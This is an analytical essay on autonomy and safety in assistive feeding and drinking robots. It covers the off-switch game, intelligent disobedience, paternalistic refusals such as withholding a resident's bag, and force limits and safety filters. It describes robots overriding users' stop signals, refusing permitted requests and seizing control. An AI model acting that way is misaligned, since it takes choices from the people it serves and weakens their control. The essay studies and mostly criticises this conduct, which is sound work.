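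A simple way to handle a carer's answers is to use them only as a starting point, mark them as such on the screen and let a single answer from the user replace them. Software could instead treat them as weaker evidence, but this is more complicated and can give the wrong result. Suppose the user's own answers reflect her real preference 90% of the time and her carer's do so 70% of the time. In a Bayesian calculation that treats the answers as independent, one answer from her outweighs two from the carer but not three. In practice, the carer's answers aren't independent, because a carer who misjudges her once will probably make the same mistake again.

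## Weighing the user's autonomy against the risk of injury

A robot that does exactly what a user wants may still injure her. Feeding robots such as FEAST therefore limit how close they come to the face. Disability advocates, clinicians and manufacturers disagree about who should set such limits and who should decide whether the user can change them.

### Five positions on risk

The classic statement of dignity of risk is *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske visited services in Sweden and Denmark, where young people had to find their own way home across Stockholm and workers operated heavy punch presses. One foreman taught deaf workers to look for signs that a machine was about to break, since they couldn't hear them. Perske argued that removing every risk holds people back and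 lowers them in the eyes of others, so "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety". The argument seems even stronger for people whose disability is purely physical, because nobody has reason to doubt that they understand the danger. However, Perske asked only for a fair and prudent share of normal risks, and a swallowing disorder makes eating steak much riskier than normal.

The independent living movement, which disabled activists in the United States built from around 1970, is more concerned with who decides. It holds that disabled people know their own needs best and should direct the help they receive. Its best argument is that people who can use their arms eat what they like without asking permission, and needing a tool to eat shouldn't change that. The movement's central demand has since entered international law. In *The Right to Independent Living and Being Included in the Community*,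 Gooding reviews the guidance a UN committee gave governments on it in 2017. Robot developers have been slower to accept the idea. According to *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), they often design for caregivers' needs and treat the user's autonomy as a problem to solve.

The UN disability convention supports the user's right to decide. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects "best interests" as a standard for adults and replaces it with the person's own will and preferences. Under the comment, any protection from undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". The strongest reason for this position is that others have long used disabled people's supposed best interests to take decisions away from them. But the committee addresses governments, so its comment doesn't oblige a company to build a robot that serves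 risky foods such as steak.

Clinicians have a duty to protect their patients from foreseeable injury. They may know about dangers a patient can't feel, such as food entering the airway without making her cough, and some of these dangers are fatal. But *Informed or misinformed consent and use of modified texture diets in dysphagia* (O'Keeffe, Leslie and colleagues, 2023) points out that this duty includes obtaining informed consent and does not give clinicians the power to impose treatment.

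A manufacturer sells the same robot to people it will never meet, so it can't assess how well each user swallows or check that they understand a risk. In many countries it is also liable if a defective design injures someone. A serious accident could lead to a recall that takes the robot away from every user, including careful ones. These are good reasons for cautious limits. But a user who goes hungry because her robot wouldn't feed her is much less likely to sue than one who chokes, so manufacturers have an incentive to be too cautious.

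*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) defines robot-mediated paternalism as an action involving a robot that is meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. By this definition, a hidden limit on bite size is paternalistic even if it is sensible. A manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by telling users what the limits are and why they exist.

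### When to act and when to ask

Before anyone weighs a risk, the software should be reasonably sure what the user wants. It can ask, but every question takes effort to answer. Suppose it is right about her wish with probability p, a mistake costs H, and asking costs c and settles the matter. Acting then costs (1 − p) × H on average, so the robot should act only when

(1 − p) × H < c

which is the same as p > 1 − c/H. With c = 0.3, the thresholds are:

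| Possible mistake | H | The robot acts only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches for the phone instead of the cup | 1 | 0.7 |
| It tilts a hot drink near her face before she is ready | 20 | 0.985 |

In the cup example, the probability that the woman wants the cup is 0.65 after her first push, so the robot asks. After her second push, the probability is 0.83 and the robot acts. If the cup holds hot coffee and the software estimates a 95% probability that she is ready to drink, tilting it has an average loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1. This is more than three times the loss from asking a question, so the robot should ask. Jain and Argall's rule, which offers help whenever the two likeliest goals are far enough apart in probability, would treat both situations alike.

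Somebody must choose H and c, because the formula doesn't determine them. If H = 1 stands for a minute spent sending the phone back, then c = 0.3 means that a question is as bad as 18 lost seconds, and H = 20 means that a scald is as bad as 20 lost minutes. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might set H at 200, which raises the threshold to 0.9985, so the robot would ask before nearly every sip. A user who drinks her coffee lukewarm might choose 2, which gives a threshold of 0.85.

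The user should also set c, since only she knows how tiring it is to answer. If she answers through a straw and sets c to 0.9, the threshold for a harmless mistake falls to 0.1. With three objects on the table, the likeliest always has a probability of at least 0.33, so the robot would never ask. It would then guess most often for the people who find it hardest to correct its mistakes. It would be better to make the questions easier to answer, for example by letting her say yes or no with one switch.

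Answers can also be wrong. If 5% of hers are, and the software acts on them without checking, asking about the hot drink has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.3. At p = 0.95, the formula would then favour tilting the cup without asking, which has an expected loss of 1. A better solution is to require two matching answers. If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong only 0.25% of the time, so the total expected loss is about 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. But a long spasm could cause errors in both answers.

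The rule covers mistakes about what she wants, not dangers she has chosen to accept. If she clearly asks for steak, p is close to 1 and the robot has little reason to ask anything more. A designer who adds the danger of choking to H might build a robot that asks "Are you sure?" at every bite until she gives up.

### The off-switch argument

If the robot acts on a wrong guess, the user needs to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot that aims to serve a person would leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or stops it. The robot doesn't know how good or bad the action would be for her, but it knows that a rational person will stop anything that makes her worse off.

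Suppose a feeding robot has a bite ready. Its software estimates an 80% chance that the user wants the bite, in which case it would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she is about to cough, in which case it would be worth −20.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Announce and wait | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the user stops the bad bites and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of her wishes gains nothing by waiting.

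If she sometimes makes mistakes, the gain shrinks. When the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, the gain is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here σ² is the robot's uncertainty about the value of an action, and E[π′] measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as its value rises. μ is the robot's best estimate of the value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot therefore has less reason to wait for her as it becomes more certain of the value or as her choices become more random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a big red off switch would be irresponsible in a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, but that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

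They are right about such a person's judgement, but the robot can observe only her signal. Suppose the fork arrives so fast that she fails to stop half of the bad bites, and spasms stop a quarter of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 4, the same as acting at once. If her signals were any less reliable, the software would calculate that ignoring them was better for her, and would treat her like the toddler despite her good judgement.

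The remedy is to improve the signal. A slower approach gives her more time, and software can learn her typical input errors, as Nejati Javaremi and colleagues' system does for sips and puffs. Near the face, the robot could also wait for a "go" signal instead of treating silence as permission. A missed signal would leave the fork where it was, but she would have to do more work at every bite. The stop switch should work regardless of what the software calculates.

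*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the argument to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning about robots that are too certain of an "irrational" person's wishes. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot less certain than the evidence justifies leaves it easy to correct but less useful. Their game also assumes that switching the robot off does no harm, which may not be true if it is feeding the user and the fork is in their mouth.

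### Solid food against clinical advice

A harder case arises when the robot has interpreted the user's request correctly. A woman with a high spinal cord injury has a swallowing disorder, and her speech and language therapist recommends soft, bite-sized food. She understands that she could choke, but she asks her feeding robot for steak.

The English Court of Appeal's *JJ v Spectrum Community Health* (2023) concerned a similar request. JJ was a quadriplegic prisoner with no teeth who lay flat on his back and could do little more than press a button with one finger. His thinking was unimpaired. He wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps, and had regularly eaten such snacks until 2021. He had choked four times in custody, though the judgment doesn't attribute any of them to sweets. Staff stopped giving him these foods after a therapist judged him to be at high risk of choking. He refused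 all food in protest and lived almost entirely on drinks for two years. He told the court that choosing what to eat was "my last shred of humanity and dignity".

The judges accepted that JJ was able to make the decision but ruled against him. A patient can refuse treatment or choose among the options on offer, but can't make clinicians provide something they consider unsafe. Feeding a person who can't feed himself counts as treatment or care. Under the care regulations, his consent would not have given the healthcare provider a defence, and its staff faced a real risk of prosecution if he died. JJ had also refused resuscitation in advance, so a carer who gave him a sweet could have done little if he choked on it.

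In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The limits of autonomy*, the barrister who represented the Royal College of Physicians in the case stresses that the ruling doesn't make risk a "trump card". The outcome depended on the consequences for other people, and the court said the balance might favour JJ in different medical circumstances. But the ruling already applies outside prisons. Viggers (2023) reports in *Can a care provider be compelled to deliver care* that a private care home successfully relied on it.

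One of the facts the judges emphasised was that JJ could not put a sweet in his own mouth. A robot could change that, but the judges didn't consider robots, so we can only guess how much difference it would make. It would probably matter least in a prison, where staff would still have to supply the sweets and load the robot. The woman has a stronger case if she lives at home, owns the robot and buys her own food.

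How well evidence supports the clinical advice also matters. O'Keeffe and colleagues find no robust evidence that soft diets and thickened drinks prevent pneumonia, and the only large randomised trial suggested that very thick drinks may make it more common and more severe. But cutting food into bite-sized pieces does reduce the risk of fatal choking. O'Keeffe and colleagues are not neutral, having long argued that clinicians overuse modified diets, but others also see drawbacks. *Decisions on eating and drinking in older adults admitted with pneumonia* links modified diets and bans on eating to dehydration, malnutrition and higher mortality, though this may be partly because sicker patients get stricter diets.

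The robot could respond to the woman's request in four ways:

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Treats her like any other diner | She may choke with nobody nearby |
| Warn, then obey | Lets her decide with the facts | Becomes pressure if repeated at every bite |
| Ask a caregiver | Brings someone who can help if she chokes | Makes her ask permission |
| Refuse | Removes the danger from the steak | Overrides her, and she may eat too little |

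None of the five positions was written for this case, but each one points to an answer:

| Position | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|
| Dignity of risk | Warn her, make the steak safer to eat, then obey |
| Independent living | Obey, and let her decide whether she wants warnings or company |
| UN convention | Obey, and offer information if she wants it |
| Clinical duty of care | Explain the risks and agree a plan with her, but refuse clearly dangerous pieces |
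| Manufacturer's liability | Refuse, or obey only within a plan from her clinician |

The positions are closer than they look, because much of the danger depends on how she eats the steak. O'Keeffe and colleagues say that staff may refuse to feed someone pieces of a dangerous size or at a dangerous speed. Staff can instead cut up the steak and wait for her to swallow each piece before offering the next. *Eating and drinking with acknowledged risks* (2021), guidance from the professional body for British speech therapists (RCSLT), accepts that people may make choices that seem unwise and recommends reducing the risk through posture, equipment and supervision.

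The robot should therefore warn her once, when she sets it up, and again only if her condition changes. It should then serve small pieces slowly while she sits upright. It can ask whether she would like someone nearby, but the caregiver should be present to help, not to give permission. The robot should refuse a piece that is clearly too large, or pause if she slides down in her chair, since she didn't agree to eat in that position. The next section discusses such refusals, known as intelligent disobedience. A flat ban on steak would be worse for her. JJ's two years without solid food were also dangerous, because eating again after so long can fatally disturb the body's salts.

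### Risks to other people

The user can accept risks to herself but not on behalf of others. If a child is sitting at the table, the robot shouldn't swing a hot drink past him at high speed, even if the user is in a hurry. The user could reasonably choose a faster final approach to her own mouth while the speed limit for movements across the table stays fixed. She also can't ignore injuries to other people when she sets H.

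Legal trouble and distress are harder to weigh. The Court of Appeal noted that JJ's death would lead to an inquest, which would be stressful for his carers. RCSLT's *Eating and drinking with acknowledged risks* (2024), a follow-up to its guidance, says that when someone needs another person to feed them, the decision "is no longer just theirs" and requires a more thorough process. A feeding robot weakens this argument, but somebody still has to prepare the food. A carer who can't bring himself to serve the steak should be free to refuse, but he shouldn't be able to lock the robot so that nobody else can serve it.

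If a relative's worry counted as much as physical danger, anyone who worried enough could overrule the user. Ghosh and colleagues imagine María, who has had a stroke and whose son wants a robot to monitor her health and alert him. She doesn't want the monitoring. Another stroke would endanger her, while her son mainly risks worry and grief, so her refusal should stand if she can make the decision herself. María also has memory problems, which makes her ability to decide less clear than that of a user with a purely physical disability.

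### Who may change the limits

In a Barcelona hospital, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients who ate yoghurt with a modified Obi feeding robot, five times each. Caregivers could easily adjust the robot, and patients reported a stronger sense of autonomy when using it. The researchers argue that a robot supports autonomy better when it can adapt to everyone involved in a patient's care. This may well be true when they all agree, but a yoghurt snack gives them little to disagree about. A robot that serves riskier food needs clearer rules, such as these:

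| Person | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Choose the food, pace, warnings and who receives alerts | Remove limits that protect other people |
| Caregiver | Stop the robot in an emergency and change settings that the user has shared | Change limits without telling her |
| Clinician | Recommend limits, with reasons and a review date | Lock them if she can decide for herself |
| Manufacturer | Fix limits on force and speed, and publish the tested range for other settings | Decide what she may eat |

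The limits that clinicians set need a review date because diets meant to be temporary tend to become permanent. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a survey in which only 20% of American speech therapists reported any follow-up more than two weeks after swallowing therapy. Clinicians and carers may still encourage a user to follow their advice. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), a relative of a care-home resident said that a robot should motivate people to attend therapy but not decide for them. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage someone who refused, though all the groups agreed that the resident should have the final say. The groups found it harder to agree when safety was at stake.

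Manufacturers' limits are the most difficult because they apply to everyone. *Institutional contexts structure wellbeing-relevant psychosocial opportunities in residential disability services*, a study of homes for disabled people in Romania, distinguishes blanket safety rules from support that fits the individual. FEAST's minimum distance worked like a blanket rule until the researchers lowered it for Whitneck. A manufacturer could let a user unlock a wider range after a supervised trial with her own chair, posture and input device. That would take more work than setting a single limit, but it would give the manufacturer evidence that the setting was reasonable for her.

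A user can also decide in advance what should happen when she can no longer answer. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that people should be able to plan this way and choose when their instructions take effect. A woman with ALS could, for example, tell the robot to keep serving solid food as long as she is able to stop it within two seconds, and to switch to soft food once she no longer can.

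## What service animals teach about obeying and refusing

Disabled people have worked with trained animals for much longer than with robots. An assistance dog follows one-word commands and gestures to do chores that its handler can't. A guide dog also refuses commands that would get its handler hurt, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. Roboticists have copied both behaviors. Obedience suits people with severe motor disabilities well, but refusal suits them much less, mainly because they can usually see a danger as well as the robot can.

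### Mobility dogs and their handlers

A mobility dog fetches and operates things for someone who has trouble moving. Disability Scoop's *Service Dogs’ Roles Are Expanding To Help More People* (2026) describes dogs that open doors, call lifts and bring remote controls and telephones. Paws for Purple Hearts' *5 Frequently Used Service Dog Commands* also lists operating light switches and drawers, and helping with undressing, which no wheelchair-mounted arm offers.

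Trainers teach each cue with one exact meaning. On the list used by Can Do Canines, a charity in Minnesota, "wait" means the dog pauses until the handler releases it or gives another cue. "Down" includes staying down, so the handler doesn't have to tell the dog to stay. According to research cited in *Service Animals* (2026), training a dog costs $45,000 to $70,000, and about half the dogs fail, mostly because of behaviour.

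Charities then match each dog to a person and train the two together. Tests also assess the dog and handler as a pair. In Purdue Extension's *4-H Service Dog Evaluation Items* (2011), from an American youth programme, the handler may give only one cue before each change of direction, speed or position. Under the same test, a dog that leaves its place to greet the judge needs more training.

Practice as a pair makes a measurable difference. In *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills*, Gácsi, Szakadát and Miklósi (2013) filmed 32 assistance dogs in Hungary carrying a basket ten metres to a marked spot for their owners, half of whom used wheelchairs. Every pair made eye contact before the dog picked up the basket. Twenty-eight owners pointed at the basket by hand. The other four pointed with their heads, mostly because they could not move their arms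 or needed both hands for the wheelchair.

All the dogs had the same training, but pairs that had worked together for less than a year needed more spoken instructions. Wheelchair users in new pairs had the most trouble getting their dogs to put the basket down. Experienced dogs walked ahead more often, which saves a wheelchair user from looking back.

### A robot that takes a dog's commands

In 2008 Hai Nguyen and Charlie Kemp built this way of working into El-E, a robot with an arm on a wheeled column. Georgia Tech's *Robotic Technology Inspired by Service Dogs* (2008) describes their study of a golden retriever named Betty and her trainers. El-E's user speaks a command and shines a laser pointer at the object, instead of gesturing as a dog's handler would. The robot could do ten of the service dogs' tasks, including opening a microwave oven and placing an item on a table.

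Betty opened drawers by tugging a towel tied to the handle. The robot El-E did the same, so it didn't have to recognise every kind of handle. Technique's *Robotic service dog replacement in development* reports that El-E succeeded with 90% of drawers and 80% of doors. The Jaco user in Quebec used the same trick when he or she tied a cable tie to the fridge handle. Adapting the kitchen is still often easier than changing the robot's software.

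The small vocabulary also suits a slow input channel. Choosing one of ten commands takes 3.3 bits, or a little under five seconds for a user who sends 0.7 bits a second. The user gives the rest of the instruction with the laser spot, which requires steady aim. Kemp's laboratory also built a head-mounted pointer. He says in Emory University's *New-Age Home Companion* that people with poor hand control are more likely to prefer it, though preferences vary a good deal. *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, by Choi, Chen and colleagues, reports that El-E succeeded in 126 of 144 attempts to deliver objects to eight patients from an ALS centre.

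Service dogs later influenced commercial robots. Toyota began its Human Support Robot in 2010 by trying to match what service dogs can do, according to SIGGRAPH's *Inspired by Service Dogs*. Kemp later co-founded Hello Robot, which makes the Stretch robot.

### Helper monkeys

Hizook, a robotics site, traces the use of laser pointers to direct assistive robots to helper monkeys, whose owners direct them in the same way. In the late 1970s the psychologist Mary Joan Willard began training capuchins in Boston to live with people who had quadriplegia. Her charity, Helping Hands, placed them for about four decades. Capuchins have hands, so they could put a straw in a drink, turn a page or scratch an itch, tasks that users of robot arms still ask for.

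The placements ended for reasons other than the monkeys' skill. Monkeys can bite and pass on diseases, and they remain wild animals even after years of training. Trainers had some of the monkeys' teeth removed, which critics considered cruel. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposed using primates as assistance animals because of the animals' welfare and the danger to people. From 2011, US disability access rules limited the term "service animal" to dogs, with a separate provision for miniature horses, so a shop or restaurant could turn a monkey away. Helping Hands eventually stopped placing monkeys, renamed itself Envisioning Access and turned to technology. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most to that decision. Any helper, animal or robot, that works near the face of someone who can't push it away has to be predictable as well as dexterous.

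### Why a guide dog refuses

Guide dogs, which serve blind people rather than people with motor disabilities, sometimes refuse commands. If the handler says "forward" and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is, because it can see the car and the handler can't. Faragó, Gácsi and colleagues, in *Why is a dog-behaviour-inspired social robot not a doggy-robot?*, cite a study of guide dogs and their owners in busy streets. Dog and owner took turns leading, depending on who had the better information, and the owners accepted this easily.

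A woman with a spinal cord injury can usually see an approaching car herself. A robot has information she lacks only in particular cases, such as when the gripper hides the cup from her, a child is standing behind her chair, or her hand is lying where she can't feel it.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sorts refusals by how much autonomy the machine has. The last column below applies the levels to a robot that serves drinks:

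| Level | Mirsky's example | A drinking robot |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience | The arm stalls |
| L1: support | A grammar checker corrects an error unasked | The robot suggests letting the coffee cool |
| L2: occasional autonomy | A guide dog refuses to cross the road | The robot won't tilt a scalding cup |
| L3: limited autonomy | A guide dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle | The robot takes over the steering and moves the cup away from her face |
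| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency | The robot breaks its speed limit to catch a falling glass |
| L5: full autonomy | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission | The robot decides she drinks too much coffee and stops serving it |

The scale is useful because it separates declining to move (L2) from seizing control (L3), which is far more alarming for someone who can't pull away. It is less clear about who makes the final decision. Mirsky says the user decides at L1 whether to accept a correction, but in one of the paper's examples, a grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

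Mirsky also wants human designers to keep ultimate control over a machine's actions. That is reasonable for a surgical robot, but an adult at home needs her own override. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) includes among its requirements a chain of command that lets the user overrule the machine's objection.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a leader (the handler) and a follower (the dog or robot). On each turn the leader proposes an action, which may reach the goal, cause harm or do neither. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. If it obeys, the action happens; otherwise nothing changes. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to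 harm.

| What happens | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| A harmful action goes ahead | −1 | −1 |
| The follower blocks a harmful action | 0 | +1 |
| The follower blocks a harmless action | 0 | −1 |

With these scores, the follower does best by blocking every harmful action and obeying everything else. Hornig and Mirsky's main result is that if a safe route to the goal exists, the best play on both sides gets the leader there in a finite number of steps. The follower gains nothing by continuing to refuse a good command, because a refusal leaves everything as it was, so the leader can repeat the command, and the follower loses another point for each unjustified refusal.

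The exception is what they call a safety trap, a set of positions from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. There, the follower can block harmful proposals forever and collect a point each time, while the leader never reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because engineers could then build the safety part without knowing the task. For a robot arm, this looks more like a defect. The game doesn't penalize the leader for a turn in which nothing happens, but a woman who can't reach her own drink gets thirstier each time the robot refuses.

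The game's environment also never changes, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge. Coffee that is too hot now will be fine in ten minutes, and a clear path across the table becomes dangerous when a child leans over it. A robot would therefore have to judge a command each time it is given, even if it has just refused it. Harm in the game is also a fixed property of an action, so the game can't represent a risk that the user has chosen to take.

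### How often a refusal would be wrong

The follower in the game never misjudges a command. A real detector sometimes will, and because nearly all commands are safe, most of its refusals will be mistakes. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about dangerous and safe commands alike. Out of 100,000 commands:

| | Dangerous commands | Safe commands |
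|---|---|---|
| Detector objects | 95 | 4,995 |
| Detector lets the command through | 5 | 94,905 |

The detector wrongly refuses about 53 commands for every one it is right to refuse. A user who gives 200 commands a day would get ten wrong refusals daily and one correct refusal about every five days. She would probably switch the detector off within a week, or learn to override it without reading the message.

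How the robot responds to a warning matters more than how accurate the detector is. When the detector flags a command, the chance of real danger is still only 1.9%. On the scale used earlier for hot drinks, a scald counts as 20 and a question as 0.3. Suppose that refusing a harmless command counts as 1. Obeying a flagged command then has an average loss of 0.37, refusing it 0.98, and asking the user 0.3. Refusing is better than obeying only if the harm is at least 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless command. Asking is better than refusing at any level of harm, provided there is time to ask and the user can judge the answer.

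Designers can also increase the share of refusals that are right by limiting which commands the detector judges. If it judges all commands, it has to be correct about 99.9% of the safe ones to make as many right refusals as wrong ones. Suppose instead that it judges only commands to tilt a cup that a sensor reads as hot, and one in ten of those is dangerous. The same 95% detector then makes 95 right refusals and 45 wrong ones per 1,000 commands.

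### The bag that may hold cigarettes

The detector also needs a definition of danger, and refusing requests on that basis can become paternalistic. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional resident called Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids, and asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is already within reach, but he insists on the bag.

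Their robot follows a five-step procedure that Mirsky and Peter Stone devised for guide robots:

1. It has standing objectives, here Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. It works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he means to do it. Because he turned down the gum, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks this plan against the standing objectives and finds a conflict with his health.
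5. It mediates. It declines to fetch the bag, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The third step is weak because a man who wants his phone will turn down gum just as a smoker will. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to cigarettes and a phone. If a man who wants either one would insist 90% of the time, the chance that he wants cigarettes is still 50% after he insists. Paster and colleagues concede that the bag might hold a phone, and that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if the choice were his.

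Even if the robot has guessed correctly, it isn't like a guide dog that sees a car its handler can't. Mohammed already knows what is in his bag and what smoking does to his lungs. The risk of smoke and fire to other residents justifies stopping him from lighting up indoors, but not keeping his belongings from him. A resident who could walk would fetch the bag himself, and nobody would search it. The robot should bring it and, at most, mention that he can't smoke inside.

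His depression would change this only if it left him unable to make the decision, and a diagnosis alone doesn't show that. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* gives a harder example, a robot that refuses to bring a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. Addiction can undermine a choice in a way that a spinal cord injury doesn't. The refusal would be easy to defend if the owner had asked for it while sober, but hard to defend if a relative or the manufacturer had set it up. Sharkey and Sharkey, quoted in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), warn that restraining people to keep them from harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics", and their warning applies to both examples.

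### Should robots fail the way dogs do?

Gácsi and colleagues argue that robots should copy how dogs behave when they can't follow a command. They gave 19 of the dogs in their study two impossible tasks. In one, an experimenter secretly removed the basket the dog had to fetch. All but one of the dogs looked at their owner, after 32 seconds on average, and about a quarter fetched or handled something else, such as the leash. In the other, the experimenter wouldn't let go of the basket, and every dog pulled at it, for 28 seconds on average.

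Forty owners then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each response by a dog would soothe their disappointment. Trying hard got a median of 5, looking at the owner 4, whining 1.5 and doing nothing 1. A robot that stops or displays an error message behaves much like the dog that does nothing. Faragó and colleagues studied a robot that copied dogs trained to help deaf people. When the doorbell rang, it led people wearing noisy earphones to the door, and looking back at them was one of its most noticeable cues. In a follow-up, the robot's appearance made little difference.

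Feil-Seifer (2014), in *The tail shouldn’t wag the dog*, argues that relations between dogs and people are not an ideal model for socially assistive robots, which help through company or coaching. According to Faragó and colleagues' reply, he thought the model would suit only companion robots and assumed it required a doglike body, which they deny. Another critic doubted that a subservient animal could be a model for a robot that needs some authority, such as a coach. Faragó and colleagues answer that guide dogs sometimes take the lead.

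For a robot arm, the objection applies less to the dogs' commands than to the way they carry them out. An arm that keeps tugging at a stuck object for 28 seconds could hurt someone, and one that brings the glasses because it can't find the phone gives its user more work. Owners may also forgive a dog because it is a dog. When the same 40 people were asked whether they could imagine having a robot instead, their median answer was 2 out of 5, and it was 1 for a robot as an emotional partner. Part of the case for dogs was that robots in 2013 communicated poorly. Today a robot can say "the coffee is at 75 degrees", which tells the user what to do next, as a hesitant shuffle can't.

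### What carries over to a robot arm

The small vocabulary that service dogs share with their handlers carries over to robots. A user with one switch is better served by ten commands that always mean the same thing than by a hundred that depend on context, and one of the ten should be the dogs' "wait". The towels tied to handles for dogs to pull also carry over unchanged.

Joint training also applies to assistive robots, and it should include refusals. Guide dog schools stage close calls with cars so that new handlers learn what a refusal feels like. During setup, a new user of a robot arm could likewise watch it refuse to tilt a scalding cup, while a trainer is there to explain why. She could then decide whether to keep the rule.

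A guide dog has broad licence to overrule its handler because the handler is blind, so that licence doesn't extend to a robotic arm whose user can see and decide for herself. The arm should refuse only when it has information she lacks, the harm would be serious and immediate, and there is no time to ask. If there is time, it should tell her what it has detected and accept her answer, unless somebody else would get hurt. A hidden child or a numb hand in the gripper's path meets this test, but the cases of the steak and Mohammed's bag do not. Automatic stops triggered by force or contact are a separate matter, since they don't depend on what the command was.

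When a guide dog refuses to cross a road, its handler is left standing safely on the pavement. But a robotic arm that refuses to continue halfway through a bite may leave a fork in the user's mouth, so its designers have to decide in advance where the arm should go after a refusal.

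## Physical safeguards and safety standards

A robot can refuse a dangerous command only if its software detects the danger. Physical safeguards limit the harm when it doesn't, for example when the camera system misidentifies a carer's face as the user's. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so designers combine several and try to keep them from failing for the same reason. If three safeguards each miss 1 danger in 20 independently, all three miss only 1 in 8,000. But if all three depend on a laptop that is down for 1 danger in 1,000, laptop failures will cause most of the cases in which all three miss.

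### Force limits and watchdogs

The University of Washington's feeding robot has several of these layers. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe working with a man with quadriplegia to list what could go wrong during a meal, including a cough, a partial bite, a press of the wrong button, a failed network and food falling off the fork.

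The robot is a Jaco arm with a force sensor on its fork. The arm abandons a movement if the force passes a limit, which depends on what the arm is doing:

| Stage | Limit | About the weight of |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the face | 1 N | 100 g |
| Picking up food | 50 N | 5 kg |
| Everything else | 4 N | 400 g |

The fork needs the high limit to pierce food such as chicken, so the safeguard depends partly on the software. An error that left the 50 N limit in place near the face would let the fork press 50 times harder than the designers intended. A sensor on the fork also can't detect the arm's elbow pressing on the user's shoulder. To keep the rest of the arm away from her, the planning software treats a shell around her and her wheelchair as an obstacle.

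A watchdog program checks that the other safeguards are working. Sixty times a second, it checks that the force sensor and the emergency button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If so, it sends an all-clear. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second, so it also stops if the watchdog crashes. The half-second delay prevents a few lost messages from interrupting the meal, but an arm moving at 10 cm a second could travel another 5 cm in that time.

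FEAST, from Jenamani and colleagues, also checks that the plate, the cup and the user's head are where they should be. At the start of a meal, its software sets a zone for each, adjusting the head zone to the user's range of movement. If the camera detects a face outside the head zone, such as that of a carer behind the wheelchair, the robot goes into a safe state. During most movements, FEAST also compares the torque in each joint with the torque predicted by a model, which can reveal a collision anywhere along the arm.

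### Yielding control and breakaway tools

When FEAST puts food inside the user's mouth, it switches to compliant control, which makes the arm give way when pushed. Jenamani and colleagues say that a user can push the arm aside with minimal force, which matters a great deal for someone who can push only with her head and lips.

The standard fork and the drinking straw are silicone, and the mouth wiper has a soft tip. The fork's holder has a weak point designed to snap under too much force, leaving only the fork tip in the user's mouth, disconnected from the robot. This is probably the most dependable safeguard, since it needs no sensor, power or software. But the user might need someone to take the loose tip out of her mouth.

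### Safety filters

A breakaway fork works only after contact. A safety filter can act earlier, by changing a command before the arm carries it out. It chooses the permitted motion closest to what the user asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_user‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_user is the user's command and u is the motion the arm will make. The control barrier function h measures the safety margin, which is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the limit. The constant γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. This permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks, so an arm that starts on the safe side never crosses the limit, provided the measurements are right and the arm responds immediately.

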